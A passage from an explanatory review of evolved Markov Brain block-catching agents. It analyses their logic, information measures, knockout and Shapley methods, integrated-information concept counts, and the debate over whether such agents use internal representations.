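Calculating the network's states by hand as a block passes shows what the formulas do. This assumes that sensors 0 to 3 run from left to right, that node 14 alone moves the agent left and node 15 alone moves it right, and that the network updates once per step. All nodes start at 0. With nothing in view, the network settles within three steps into a resting state in which only nodes 4 and 12 are on and the agent stands still. Because node 4 is on, sensor 0 can't set the latch.

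Suppose a block drifts in from the left. The table shows what the sensors detect at each step and which nodes are on after the update.

| Step | Small block: sensors | Nodes on | Large block: sensors | Nodes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 4, 12 | 1000 | 4, 12 |
| 2 | 1100 | 4 | 1100 | 4 |
| 3 | 0100 | 4, 5 | 1100 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | 0000 | 5, 12 | 1100 | 5 |
| 5 | 0010 | 12 | 0110 | 5, 7, 14 |
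| 6 | 0011 | 12, 15 | 0011 | 7, 10, 14 |
| 7 | 0011 | 12, 15 | 0001 | 4, 5 |

The agent treats the two blocks differently from step 5 onwards. It moves right with the small block, keeping it overhead until it lands. With the large block, it moves two steps left and lets the block drift away.

Node 12 lets the network use its blind gap to tell large blocks from small ones. While sensor 3 and node 7 are off, node 12 is off if sensor 1 was on one step earlier, and on otherwise. The second term for node 14 fires the left motor if sensor 2 is on while nodes 10 and 12 are off. In effect, the agent retreats if a block reaches the far side of the gap only one step after it was still on the near side. A large block is long enough to do this, but a small one disappears into the gap for a step, so node 12 is back on when it reappears.

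The same assumptions fail for small blocks that drift in from the right. According to the formulas, the agent takes one step to the right and then stands still while the block passes over it, yet Marstaller and colleagues report that this network catches every small block. Reversing only the sensors or only the motors doesn't help, because the agent would then follow any block that touches sensor 3 first, including large ones. So either the timing in the simulation was different or the formulas contain an error. The ruler account plausibly explains how the network handles half its trials, but confirming it would require running the original network.

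Marstaller and colleagues also measured how much this network's key nodes represent about each feature, but they don't relate these values to the formulas. The formulas help to explain why a node can carry a little information about several features. Node 6 turns on if sensor 0 detects something while node 4 is off, and it stays on until node 4 turns on. Its state probably depends on the block's size, side and direction, but doesn't correspond to any one of them. Node 12 mostly holds an inverted copy of an earlier reading from sensor 1. Its R would measure the information that this old reading adds to the present ones, and the formula for node 14 shows how the network uses it.

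### Exact but opaque

Marstaller and colleagues call such networks epistemically opaque, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term, by which they mean that people don't understand the designs on a fundamental level. The term may seem odd for eight formulas that fit on half a page. The researchers attribute this opacity to the amount of computation needed to find the shortest formulas, but that can't be the main problem here, because the longest of these tables has 128 rows and a computer can easily find its shortest sum of terms. Removing the unnecessary condition from node 5 also doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

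Feedback is a bigger obstacle. Each formula covers one step, but catching a block takes many, and the formulas grow when one substitutes them into each other. Node 6 depends on three values one step ahead. Two steps ahead, it is

$$n_6'' = \big[(n_2 \land \lnot n_6) \lor (\lnot n_2 \land n_5)\big] \land \big[n_0' \lor (\lnot n_4 \land (n_0 \lor n_6))\big]$$

which depends on six. One of them, $n_0'$, is what sensor 0 will show at the next step, and no formula gives that. It depends on where the block is and how the agent moves in the meantime, so the logic of the network alone isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

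The formulas also refer to nodes, not to things in the world. "Sensor 2 is on and node 12 is off" is exact, but it means "a large block is passing to the right" only because of how wide the gap is, how fast blocks fall, and what the agent was doing a step earlier. If the gap were narrower, the same formula would mean something else. The explanation above needed the formulas, the body's layout, the game's rules and a trial to follow, and it covers two of the four kinds of trial.

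Hintze and colleagues also suggest reading the logic by treating the whole brain as a finite state machine. They record its complete state at every update and draw an arrow from each state to the next, labelled with the input that caused the change. The diagram shows how the past affects the network's next response, information that separate formulas scatter over many nodes. But the diagram grows quickly. The perfect player has eight working nodes besides its sensors, which allow 256 possible internal states. Each state could have up to 16 outgoing arrows, one for each sensor pattern, though only eight patterns occur in this game. Drawing only the transitions that happen during play makes the diagram manageable but omits what the network would do in other circumstances.

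Evolution also does not tend to simplify circuits. In *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico*, Tehrani-Saleh (2021) began some runs with a simple hand-written motion detector, and evolution made it more complex.

### Is finding the smallest circuit really hard?

Finding minimal logic, which is claimed to be intractable, is a more general problem than shortening one formula at a time, because a circuit can compute an intermediate result once and use it in several places. In the perfect player, $n_3 \land \lnot n_7$ appears in the formulas for nodes 10, 12 and 15, but a circuit would need to compute it only once. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide whether a function with a given truth table has a circuit of at most $s$ gates.

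A proposed circuit is easy to check against the table, so the problem is in the class NP. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) says it is still unknown, after decades of work, whether the problem is also NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of AI-generated results from October of that year, settles many old questions in theoretical computer science but lists no result on this one.

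There are still good reasons to think the problem is hard. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) explains that its hardness follows from standard assumptions in cryptography, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) gives further evidence by proving NP-hardness for a version of the problem in which computations can consult a shared random function. NP-hardness is difficult to prove for the ordinary problem because the usual kind of proof would also establish limits on what small circuits can compute, and nobody knows how to prove those limits. Kabanets and Cai found this in 2000, in the paper that Marstaller and colleagues cite.

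Several variants are already known to be NP-hard. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) lists the problem of finding the shortest OR of ANDs, the form most of the formulas above take, and the problem of finding the smallest circuit with several outputs. The several-output problem is closest to minimising a whole Markov Brain, since all the brain's nodes can share intermediate results. A third variant, in which parts of the table are left blank, is NP-hard under randomised reductions.

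Some proofs that the smallest Boolean formula is hard to find relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the results derived from it may still be true but now need another proof. Results that assume only that P and NP differ are unaffected, and Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that whether they differ was still an open question in December.

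For Markov Brains, the truth table can become too large even before anyone tries to simplify it, because its size doubles with each relevant node. A table for all 16 nodes has 65,536 rows, which is manageable, but one for 50 nodes would have about a thousand trillion. Using a separate table for each node helps only if each node depends on few others.

### Inferring logic from activity

Many biologists use transfer entropy to infer from recordings which neurons influence which, since they have no genome that lists a brain's gates. Evolved networks are a good test of this method because their genomes do list the gates, so the results can be checked. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested it on Markov Brains with 16 nodes, built only from deterministic gates with two inputs and one output.

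Tehrani-Saleh and Adami chose two tasks that neuroscientists have studied closely, and for each they evolved 100 populations for 10,000 generations. In motion detection, two neighbouring sensors each give a reading at two successive moments, and the network must report movement in one direction, the other, or neither. The classic circuit for this, the Reichardt detector, delays one sensor's signal and compares it with the other's, much as node 12 and sensor 2 do in the block-catcher. In sound localisation, a sound reaches two "ears" at slightly different times, and the network must use the difference to identify which of five angles the sound came from.

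Adding up the transfer entropies from a gate's two random inputs misses 1 bit for an XOR gate and 0.19 bits for an AND gate. Watching one input of an XOR gate alone doesn't help predict the output, even though flipping that input always flips the output.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami first estimated the total error in transfer entropy from the kinds of gate that evolved. They removed gates one at a time to find those whose loss lowered fitness, then added up the error for those gates. In motion detection, transfer entropy would account correctly for 3.31 bits per network and incorrectly for 1.33, or about 29% of the total. In sound localisation, it would account correctly for 3.95 bits and incorrectly for 2.39, or about 38%. These figures are rough because they are based on the assumption that every gate receives random, independent inputs.

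The second test used recordings of the networks' activity. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated transfer entropy for every pair of nodes and treated any value above zero as a connection. To determine the correct connections for comparison, they derived each node's Boolean function from the complete table of 65,536 states. This method also excludes nodes that feed into a gate without affecting the result.

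| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect networks | 98 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Average number of gates | 7.92 | 9.14 |
| Gates whose removal lowers fitness | 5.23 | 7.13 |
| Recorded states per network | 64 | 20 |
| Real connections found, average | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Share of real connections found | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False connections, average | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Share of unconnected pairs wrongly reported | 7.7% | 18.5% |

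Almost all of the 256 possible pairs are unconnected, so even the small error rate implied by the last row produces many false connections. Only about a quarter of the connections inferred from transfer entropy were real in the motion detectors, and fewer than a fifth in the sound localisers. Some of the false ones ran backwards, from a node to one that influences it.

Hidden logic such as XOR explains connections that the method missed, but there were only two or three of those per network. The false arrows were a much larger problem and have a different cause. Each sound localiser went through just five trials of four recorded states, which gives 15 state transitions. With so few transitions, unrelated nodes will often appear to predict each other by coincidence. Recording for longer wouldn't help, because the networks are deterministic and the trials already included every input in the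 task. Using a longer stretch of each node's past or raising the threshold above zero reduces the coincidences but also causes the method to miss more real connections.

These were favourable conditions, with no noise and access to every node. Neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons, and those are noisy, though they can often collect far more varied data than a task with five possible inputs provides. So the error rates don't apply directly to brains.

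Recordings also can't reveal rules for situations that never come up, whatever measure one applies to them. The XOR in node 12 of the block-catcher is an example. Sensors 1 and 3 are never on together, because no block is wide enough to cover both. For every pattern the agent can encounter, the formula for node 12 gives the same result as a shorter one without the XOR:

$$n_{12}' = (\lnot n_1 \land \lnot n_7) \lor (\lnot n_3 \land n_7)$$

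The two formulas disagree only when sensors 1 and 3 are both on and node 7 is off. This combination never occurs in the 80 trials, so even perfect recordings of them would not show which formula the gates compute. The shorter formula is enough to explain how the agent plays, but predicting what it would do with a block five units wide could require the longer one.

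## Does the network use the information it holds?

A node can hold information about a block without affecting how the agent moves. The delay line that no gate reads was an invented example, but *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) cites two similar findings from real brains. In one, the information investigators could decode from the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, was irrelevant to behaviour. In the other, information about a task was common in regions of macaque brains that played no causal part in it.

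A node's activity also doesn't show how much the node contributes to the output. Fakhar and colleagues trained a recurrent network to continue a chaotic signal and measured what each node added to the output. One node contributed a large share even though its activity barely fluctuated, because later steps in the network transformed its faint signal.

R, fragmentation and flow graphs all come from recordings of undisturbed play, so they can't show whether the network uses a piece of information. A knockout tests this directly by disabling a node and checking whether the agent's score drops when it plays again.

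### What to put in place of a node

Disabling a node means forcing it to a fixed value, and the result can depend on the value chosen. Hintze and Adami describe a node that is always at 1. Forcing it to 1 changes nothing, which makes the node seem to have no function, but forcing it to −1 may change the output a great deal. They chose 0 for their networks, which compute weighted sums. A zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, so forcing a node to 0 is equivalent to deleting it and all its connections.

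Neither value is neutral in this way in a Markov Brain, where 0 and 1 are both ordinary states. Suppose a motor fires only when nodes A and B are both on, A holds the block's direction, and B is always on. B has zero entropy, so it can't carry information about anything. Yet forcing B to 0 keeps the motor from ever firing, and an investigator who tried only that value might conclude that B stores something important. A drop in performance shows that the rest of the network depends on the node having its usual value, but doesn't establish that the network uses information in the node.

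Random replacement values cause a similar problem. If a node normally stays at 0 throughout the game but is connected to a motor, noise will sometimes turn it on and move the agent.

An investigator could instead give the node the value it had at the same step of another, randomly chosen trial. The node would then keep its usual range of values and lose only its connection with the current block. In the AND example, B would stay on and the knockout would have no effect, as it should. This method can still create combinations of node values that never occur in normal play.

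### Two copies of the same bit

Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose blocks drift left and right equally often, and nodes A and B both hold the direction of drift, 1 for right and 0 for left. A motor should fire only when a block drifts right, and it fires if either node is on.

| Nodes forced to a value | What the motor does | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the direction | 100% |
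| A to 0 | Follows B | 100% |
| B to 0 | Follows A | 100% |
| A and B to 0 | Never fires | 50% |
| A to 1 | Always fires | 50% |

Forcing the nodes to 0 one at a time suggests that neither matters, because the remaining node still supplies the same information. Forcing A to 1 suggests that A is essential, because an OR gate outputs 1 whenever any of its inputs is 1.

Knocking out sets of nodes reveals the redundancy, and the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, summarizes the results as one number per node. This number is the average change in performance when the node is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the nodes could be added. In the example, with missing nodes set to 0, A adds nothing if B is already present and 50 percentage points if it isn't. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 25 points, and the two values sum to the 50-point difference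 between the intact network and one without either node. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* set out this approach in 2005 for data from gene and neuron knockouts.

Single knockouts can mislead badly, as one evolved network shows. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used NEAT to evolve a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network receives 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game and chooses among six actions. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

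Removing node 0 with all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score. But cutting only the connection from node 0 to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders and found that node 0 was the most influential node in the network. They trace the most critical contributions to connections through which two nodes inhibit each other and themselves. Unlike a removed node, a node that has lost its self-inhibition still sends signals, presumably the wrong ones.

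The two methods also identified different nodes as harmful. Removing either node 4 or node −5 alone improved the score, but the Shapley analysis gave a negative value to node −4 instead.

Shapley values are a fairer summary than single knockouts, but they measure something slightly different from a node's role in the intact network. In about half of the comparisons being averaged, at least half of the other nodes are already missing, so a node can have a high value because of what it adds to networks that barely work.

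Few studies can check such rankings, because nobody knows the correct ranking for an evolved network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial system of 24 components whose roles are known in advance. In three redundant pairs, as with A and B, removing one member does little, but removing both destroys the function. The system also contains standby spares. Removing the active component does harm, but substituting its spare restores the function.

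### Information that passes from input to output

Knocking out every possible set of nodes in a network of $n$ nodes takes $2^n$ experiments. Hintze and Adami looked for a way to tell from recordings which sets are worth testing. Their measure, relay information, is the information from input to output that passes through a given set of nodes and no others.

They consider a network with one hidden layer, so everything the output receives from the input must pass through the hidden nodes. They divide these nodes into a set $Y_R$, which they want to test, and the remaining nodes, $Y_0$. In the notation used here, relay information is

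$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}}{:}X_{\text{out}}{:}Y_R|Y_0)$$

where $X_{\text{in}}$ is the correct answer for the input and $X_{\text{out}}$ is the network's answer. It is the triple information among these two and the set, once the states of the remaining nodes are known. R conditions on the sensors and leaves out the network's output, whereas relay information includes the output and conditions on the rest of the hidden layer. Hintze and Adami added this condition so that an idle node wouldn't get credit for copying a node that does the work.

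The formula becomes simpler if the network always answers correctly. Triple information is the difference between two ordinary conditional ones:

$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}}{:}X_{\text{out}}|Y_0) - I(X_{\text{in}}{:}X_{\text{out}}|Y_0,Y_R)$$

The second term is zero because the hidden nodes together determine the output. In the first term, the two answers are identical, which leaves

$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}}|Y_0)$$

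Relay information is then the uncertainty about the correct answer for someone who can read only the remaining nodes. The network should lose roughly this much information if the set is knocked out.

In each of three pairs of nodes, the motor correctly indicates the direction of drift, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

| What the motor reads | Information in A alone | Relayed through A | Relayed through A and B | Forcing A to 0 |
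|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B, two copies | 1 | 0 | 1 | No effect |
| Only A, while B is an idle copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | Motor stops working |
| A XOR B, an encrypted pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | Motor no longer follows the direction |

Relay information correctly predicts the effect of the knockout for the working copies and the encrypted pair, while the information in A alone gives the wrong prediction for both. Relay information fails for the idle copy because B also reveals the direction, so no information appears to pass through A alone, even though the network uses only A. No other measure based on recordings could do better, because the recordings for the first two rows are identical. Telling those rows apart requires intervening on the network or looking at its wiring, as with the undecided arrows in the flow graphs.

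### Removing one node at a time

There are also $2^n$ sets to consider when calculating relay information, so Hintze and Adami use a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back. All the hidden nodes start in $Y_R$. The program tries moving each one into $Y_0$, calculates how much relay information would remain, and makes the move that preserves the most. It repeats this until one node is left in $Y_R$. The order of removal ranks the nodes from least to most important.

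For 20 hidden nodes, the greedy search needs at most 210 calculations, instead of the roughly one million an exhaustive search needs. On a desktop computer, the greedy search took about 30 seconds and the exhaustive one about 24 hours. Hintze and Adami estimate that the greedy search could handle a network of 1,000 nodes in 24 hours. Their estimate follows from the number of node sets to evaluate, but each calculation would also involve 50 times as many nodes, and the same recordings would cover a much smaller share of the nodes' possible joint patterns.

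Hintze and Adami define a node's importance as the total loss of information up to and including its own removal, because the loss at that removal alone can be misleading. Suppose relay information falls from 1 bit to 0.9 when the first of three nodes is removed, and to 0 when the second is removed. Removing the third then causes no further loss, even though it may have been just as necessary as the second. Under their definition, the three nodes score 0.1, 1 and 1.

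The search can fail when nodes hold redundant information. In Hintze and Adami's example, three nodes carry the information together, and two other nodes carry all of it again. Removing any one of the five loses nothing, so all five look equally unimportant. If the program removes one of the three, the search ends with the set of two, but if it removes one of the two, the search ends with the set of three. The search could follow every possibility whenever there is a tie, but they didn't try this because it would take much longer and they expected redundant sets to be uncommon.

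Their account of this failure doesn't quite match their formula, because it measures the information in the remaining nodes without conditioning on the ones already removed. Measured that way, either of two copies can be removed without losing information, and the one removed first ranks last. Under the conditional formula, removing either copy cuts relay information from 1 bit to 0, so the search keeps the two together. The unconditioned measure finds nodes that are enough to carry the information, which could be either copy, while the conditional one finds nodes whose loss would destroy it, which includes both. A ranking therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it.

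### A network with known parts

Hintze and Adami also tested the method on networks that were not evolved. The digit-recognising network mentioned earlier, which has 20 hidden nodes, was trained by a gradient method and classified about 96% of its training images correctly. Since nobody knew what each hidden node did, they also built a control. They trained ten small networks with two hidden nodes each, every one to distinguish a different digit from the other nine, and then combined them into a network with 20 hidden nodes. They set all weights between the parts to zero and did no further training, so it is known which two hidden nodes in the control are used to recognise each digit.

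The search found the right pair of nodes for each digit, apart from some noise and one extra node that seemed to relay information about the digit 1 but was entirely redundant. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread haphazardly over many nodes, and removing a single relay node often had little effect.

Hintze and Adami also compared the greedy search with the exhaustive one. Fewer than 0.9% of sets carried more information than those the greedy search chose. The greedy search therefore finds good sets, but not necessarily the best, since 0.9% of a million sets is still about 9,000.

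They then knocked out sets of hidden nodes and measured the loss of accuracy. Larger sets tend to relay more information, and removing them also tends to do more damage, so they included set size in their regression to separate its effect from that of relay information. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the knockout effect in the control and at least 45% in the ordinary network. It was a much better predictor than set size in both.

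They attribute the weaker result in the ordinary network to its more widely spread information. Reducing each node to one bit may also contribute, because a knockout removes the node's whole value, while the analysis records only which of two groups that value belonged to. Relay information leaves up to 55% of the variance unexplained, so in an ordinary network it helps an investigator choose which sets of nodes to knock out but can't replace the knockouts.

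### Information that doesn't stay put

In a recurrent network, the experimenter must also choose when to knock out a node. Hintze and colleagues (2025) extended relay information to recurrent networks with 12 hidden nodes, again produced by gradient training. In one task, the network was shown a moving block and later had to report its size, direction and brightness. In the other, it had to remember whether each of three sensors had deviated upwards or downwards. They trained 20 networks for each combination of task, design and delay until every network was at least 98% accurate.

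They calculated relay information only for moments after the last input had arrived, when the network only had to retain information. Then they set whole groups of nodes to 0, because noise in one node soon spreads to all the others and the networks tolerated some damage to single nodes. Zeroing the nodes that the search had picked for one fact, such as the block's size, lowered accuracy on that fact more than on the others. This is better evidence than a general drop in accuracy, which could come from disturbing any part of the network.

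The information didn't always stay in the same nodes, however. In plain recurrent networks trained to answer after a fixed delay, it moved from node to node at each step. In LSTM and GRU networks, which have built-in controls for storing and clearing values, it mostly settled within about three steps. Plain networks also kept it in place when trained with varying delays. Knocking out a node may therefore be harmless at one step but disastrous at the next. Hintze and colleagues used the same one-at-a-time search, so their results have the same problem with redundant nodes.

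### Counting irreducible causes and effects

Another approach examines what each part of a network can do, rather than what it did during a recording. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) distinguishes measures based on observed activity from measures based on intervention. Observational measures reflect only the states an agent passes through while playing, whereas interventional measures use every state, as if someone had set the network to each one equally often and noted what followed. The two can give quite different results for the same evolved agent.

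The most developed interventional measures come from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began. One can use its measures without accepting what it claims about consciousness. The theory calls a node or set of nodes in a particular state a mechanism. The mechanism's state limits which states the network could have been in one step earlier, and which it can be in one step later. If it limits both in a way that its parts don't when taken separately, it has irreducible causes and effects, and the theory calls what it does a "concept". (Some papers on block catching use the same word for a feature, such as the block's size, which is a different thing.)

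Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three connected nodes. Node C computes A XOR B. A is on and B is off, so C is certain to be on at the next step. If the signal from B to C is replaced with random values, C is equally likely to be on or off, whatever A does. This cut moves half of the probability from "on" to "off", so the irreducible effect of A and B together is 0.5. In general, the irreducible effect is measured using whichever cut makes the least difference, out of all the ways to cut the mechanism apart.

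The same calculation for the previous step gives an irreducible cause of 0.33. The pair's integrated information is the smaller of the two:

$$\varphi = \min(\varphi_{\text{cause}}, \varphi_{\text{effect}}) = \min(0.33, 0.5) = 0.33$$

This is above zero, so the pair counts as a concept. A, B and C also count individually, for a total of four concepts. Two nodes with separate inputs and separate outputs wouldn't count as a pair, because cutting them apart changes nothing. The count can therefore reflect joint effects like those in encrypted circuits.

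### More memory, more concepts

Albantakis and colleagues used this count to study how networks adapt to games of different difficulty. Their agents have four hidden nodes, so they can have at most 15 concepts, one for each non-empty set of hidden nodes. Sensors and motors can't take part because sensors have no causes inside the network and motors have no effects there.

They evolved 50 populations in each of four block-catching games. Every 512 generations along the line of descent, they counted the concepts in each state the network entered during its 128 trials, then averaged the counts, weighting each state by how often it occurred.

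| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Perfect at the end | Average rank correlation, concepts and fitness | Lines with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 of 50 | 0.38 | 34 of 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 of 50 | 0.55 | 42 of 50 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 of 50 | 0.47 | 39 of 50 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 of 50 | 0.71 | 48 of 50 |

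The number of concepts grew as the agents adapted. But the correlations are within lines of descent, so the objection to the rise of R over the generations also applies to them.

Comparing the games is more informative. Agents reached almost the same fitness in the first two, but in the second no single sensor pattern reveals the block's size, so the agent has to work it out from memory. With only one working hidden node, the best agents scored 92.2% in the first game and 75% in the second. Networks evolved in the second game had more concepts than those evolved in the first (p < 0.001). Those in the hardest game also had more than those in the easiest, even though they played worse (p = 0.002).

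Albantakis and colleagues also ran the easiest game with one of the agent's two sensors disabled. The blocks and rules stayed the same, but the agent now had to rely on memory to tell the sizes apart. Average fitness fell to 82.8%, and the networks evolved more concepts than those with both sensors (p < 0.001). The variety of blocks alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between games.

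Other handicaps had weaker effects. With one motor disabled, only the ten fittest lines had significantly more concepts than normal agents. When each sensor reading had a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of concepts didn't change, although it was higher in the 20 lines that performed best with the noise. Both results are less convincing than the one for the missing sensor because they depend on selecting the fittest lines afterwards.

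### A count without meanings

Unlike R, this count doesn't require researchers to list features of the environment. It could include a mechanism that tracks "large and drifting left, or out of sight" even if nobody had thought of that combination. But the count doesn't show what a mechanism tracks, because the mechanism's causes and effects are states of the network.

Albantakis and colleagues interpret one case by hand. In the agent that played the hardest game best, two of the hidden nodes are on together while the agent follows a block to the right. The three hidden nodes then move to a state that again turns on the right motor, so the researchers read the pair as "keep going right". A different pair does the same for the left. The researchers had to look at what the agent was doing to find these meanings, and they left a fuller interpretation outside the study.

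The count also doesn't show that a mechanism helps the agent. Two hidden nodes that only copied each other would each have a cause and an effect, and add two concepts without ever influencing a motor. An investigator would still need to knock them out to see whether the agent plays worse.

In *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019) used a faster substitute for a full analysis of how far a network integrates information, which took about 24 hours for one agent at one moment. Their agents had to learn during their lives how each of four actions moved them, and 13 of 200 runs produced good learners. According to the abstract, learning increased integration, but in the results section the substitute measure fell, both over the generations and during the good learners' lives. Sheneman and colleagues point out that random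 networks can also have high values. Good performance required a minimum amount of integration, but a high amount didn't imply good performance.

Intervention can also be used to ask what caused a particular action. Albantakis describes a companion measure for this, which compares how likely a candidate cause is, given the action, with how likely it is once the link between them has been cut:

$$\alpha = \log_2\frac{p(\text{cause}\,|\,\text{action})}{p(\text{cause}\,|\,\text{action, link cut})}$$

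The formula distinguishes the two cases of copies from earlier that looked identical in recordings. Suppose both copies are on and the motor fires. If the motor reads A OR B, it fires in three of the four possible combinations of A and B, and A is on in two of those three. The probability that A was on is then 2/3, compared with 1/2 when the link is cut, so $\alpha$ is $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.42 bits, for A and likewise for B. If the motor reads only A, $\alpha$ is 1 bit for A and 0 for B.

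## Do evolved agents need internal representations at all?

A sceptic can accept that knockouts change an agent's behaviour and still doubt that the agent represents anything. The agent might be able to do the task without representing the block internally, or its hidden nodes might affect its behaviour without representing anything.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against representation in his 1991 article *Intelligence without representation*. The classical approach to AI gave a robot a central processor that kept an explicit description of its surroundings. Brooks instead proposed layers of simple behaviours that connect sensing directly to action and interact with one another. He argued that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look at a wall instead of consulting a stored description of it. Marstaller and colleagues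 disagree with Brooks but credit his design with reaching the intelligence of an insect.

An agent can rely on its current sensor readings alone only if they distinguish the situations it needs to tell apart, but it can often get such readings by moving. In *Active categorical perception in an evolved anthropomorphic robotic arm*, Tuci, Massera and Nolfi describe this approach, called active perception, as treating perception as a way of acting.

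In the block-catching task, a reflex agent with two gates and no hidden nodes can react to small blocks and ignore large ones. Its sensors are numbered 0 to 3 from left to right. One gate moves the agent left if sensor 1 is on and sensor 0 is off, and the other moves it right if sensor 2 is on and sensor 3 is off. If both gates fire, they cancel out. The agent moves only for the sensor patterns 0100 and 0010, which only small blocks produce.

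Suppose a small block drifts in from the left. When the pattern becomes 0100, the agent steps left while the block moves right, so the block crosses the gap and the pattern changes to 0010. The agent then steps right at the block's speed, and the two stay together until the block lands. A small block drifting left ends up over sensor 1 in the same way. This works from every starting position, so the agent catches all 40 small blocks. It stands still for large blocks and avoids 22 of 40.

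The reflex therefore gets 62 of 80 trials right, or 77.5%, without any memory. The agent also moves to a position where its sensors show both the size and the direction of every small block. Schossau and colleagues report that imperfect evolved players usually get stuck at about 80% of the maximum fitness, though not necessarily with this strategy.

All 18 failures involve large blocks. A reflex for running away from them is hard to add because the agent can't tell from the pattern 1100 which way a block is drifting. If it always moves left when it sees 1100, it travels along with large blocks drifting left and catches them. Always moving right fails for large blocks drifting right.

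### Beer's circle-catcher

The strongest sceptical case concerns an agent that does have internal states. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a network that evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds as they fell straight down. Seven rays measure the distance to the object, and each feeds a sensory neuron. These neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons.

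The neurons change continuously instead of in steps. In simplified form, the state $s_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(s_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

where $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $j$, $\theta_j$ is a bias, $\sigma$ squashes its input to between 0 and 1, and $I_i$ is the input from a ray. A neuron's state therefore depends on its past as well as on present input.

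The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It moves to centre the object in its field of view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans narrow until the agent is centred below it, but if it is a diamond, the agent swings far to one side.

Beer treats the network, the body and the environment as one system. Its state at any moment is a point in a 16-dimensional space, given by the states of 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical positions relative to the agent. Each trial is a curve through that space. Explaining the agent's behaviour means explaining where the curve settles, what deflects it, and how small differences between objects send it different ways. Beer then breaks this explanation down into the interaction between agent and environment, and finally into the properties of the neurons.

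In this account, a neuron's state matters because it affects how the system responds to later input and what it can do next. Giving the state a meaning, such as "diamond", adds nothing to the equations. Beer writes that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", because the distinction arises only over time, as the network, its body and its environment interact.

One of the agent's failures illustrates the appeal of this view. If a diamond starts exactly above the agent's centre, the agent catches it instead of avoiding it, because the network, body and object are all mirror-symmetric and nothing can push the agent to one side. The equations predict this mistake, but someone told only that the network detects diamonds would expect the agent to avoid this one too.

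But a complete description isn't always a useful explanation, as with the eight Boolean formulas of the perfect block-catcher. Saying that a node holds the direction of drift summarises many trajectories and predicts what should happen if an experimenter flips the node. Beer's equations give that prediction too, but only after someone has solved them for that case. His description is also compatible with R, which one could calculate from recordings of the same trajectories. The dispute is over whether that number should be called "representation" and whether it helps to explain anything.

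### Problems that need more than looking

Clark and Toribio replied to the sceptics that examples like Brooks's robots come from problems where the present input is enough, not from representation-hungry ones. Marstaller and colleagues use this argument to defend their choice of task. They say that Beer's agent can manage without memory because once its network has settled into a stable state for one kind of object, that state can drive the movement directly. In their own task, the blocks drift sideways, so the agent must compare readings from at least two moments.

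This shows that a perfect block-catcher needs some trace of the past, but not that the trace must represent the block. Carvalho and Nolfi's maze robots, for example, stored the information they needed in their own position.

The philosopher Andy Clark replied directly to Beer in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* (2004). He imagines a child playing the circle-and-diamond game who makes a wrong move and immediately knows it is wrong. Her judgement conflicts with her action. An analysis that treats every influence on her movement alike would miss this difference, so Clark wants to reserve talk of content for the influences that work through what she thinks or remembers. This would also distinguish misrepresenting an object from failing at the task, because the child could represent the object correctly and still act wrongly.

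Clark concedes that Beer's agent shows no such gap, since its movements are the only evidence of its judgements, and that he may seem to be changing the standard. His argument therefore concerns what more complex agents will need. Still, investigators could run a modest version of the test on evolved networks. They could look for trials in which a hidden node encodes the correct size but the agent makes the wrong move, then correct the connection to the motors and see whether the agent succeeds.

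### Movements that the sensors don't predict

Marstaller and colleagues also tested whether their agents were reacting to present input. They calculated predictive information, the information that the sensors share with the motors one step later:

$$I_{\text{pred}} = I(S_t{:}A_{t+1})$$

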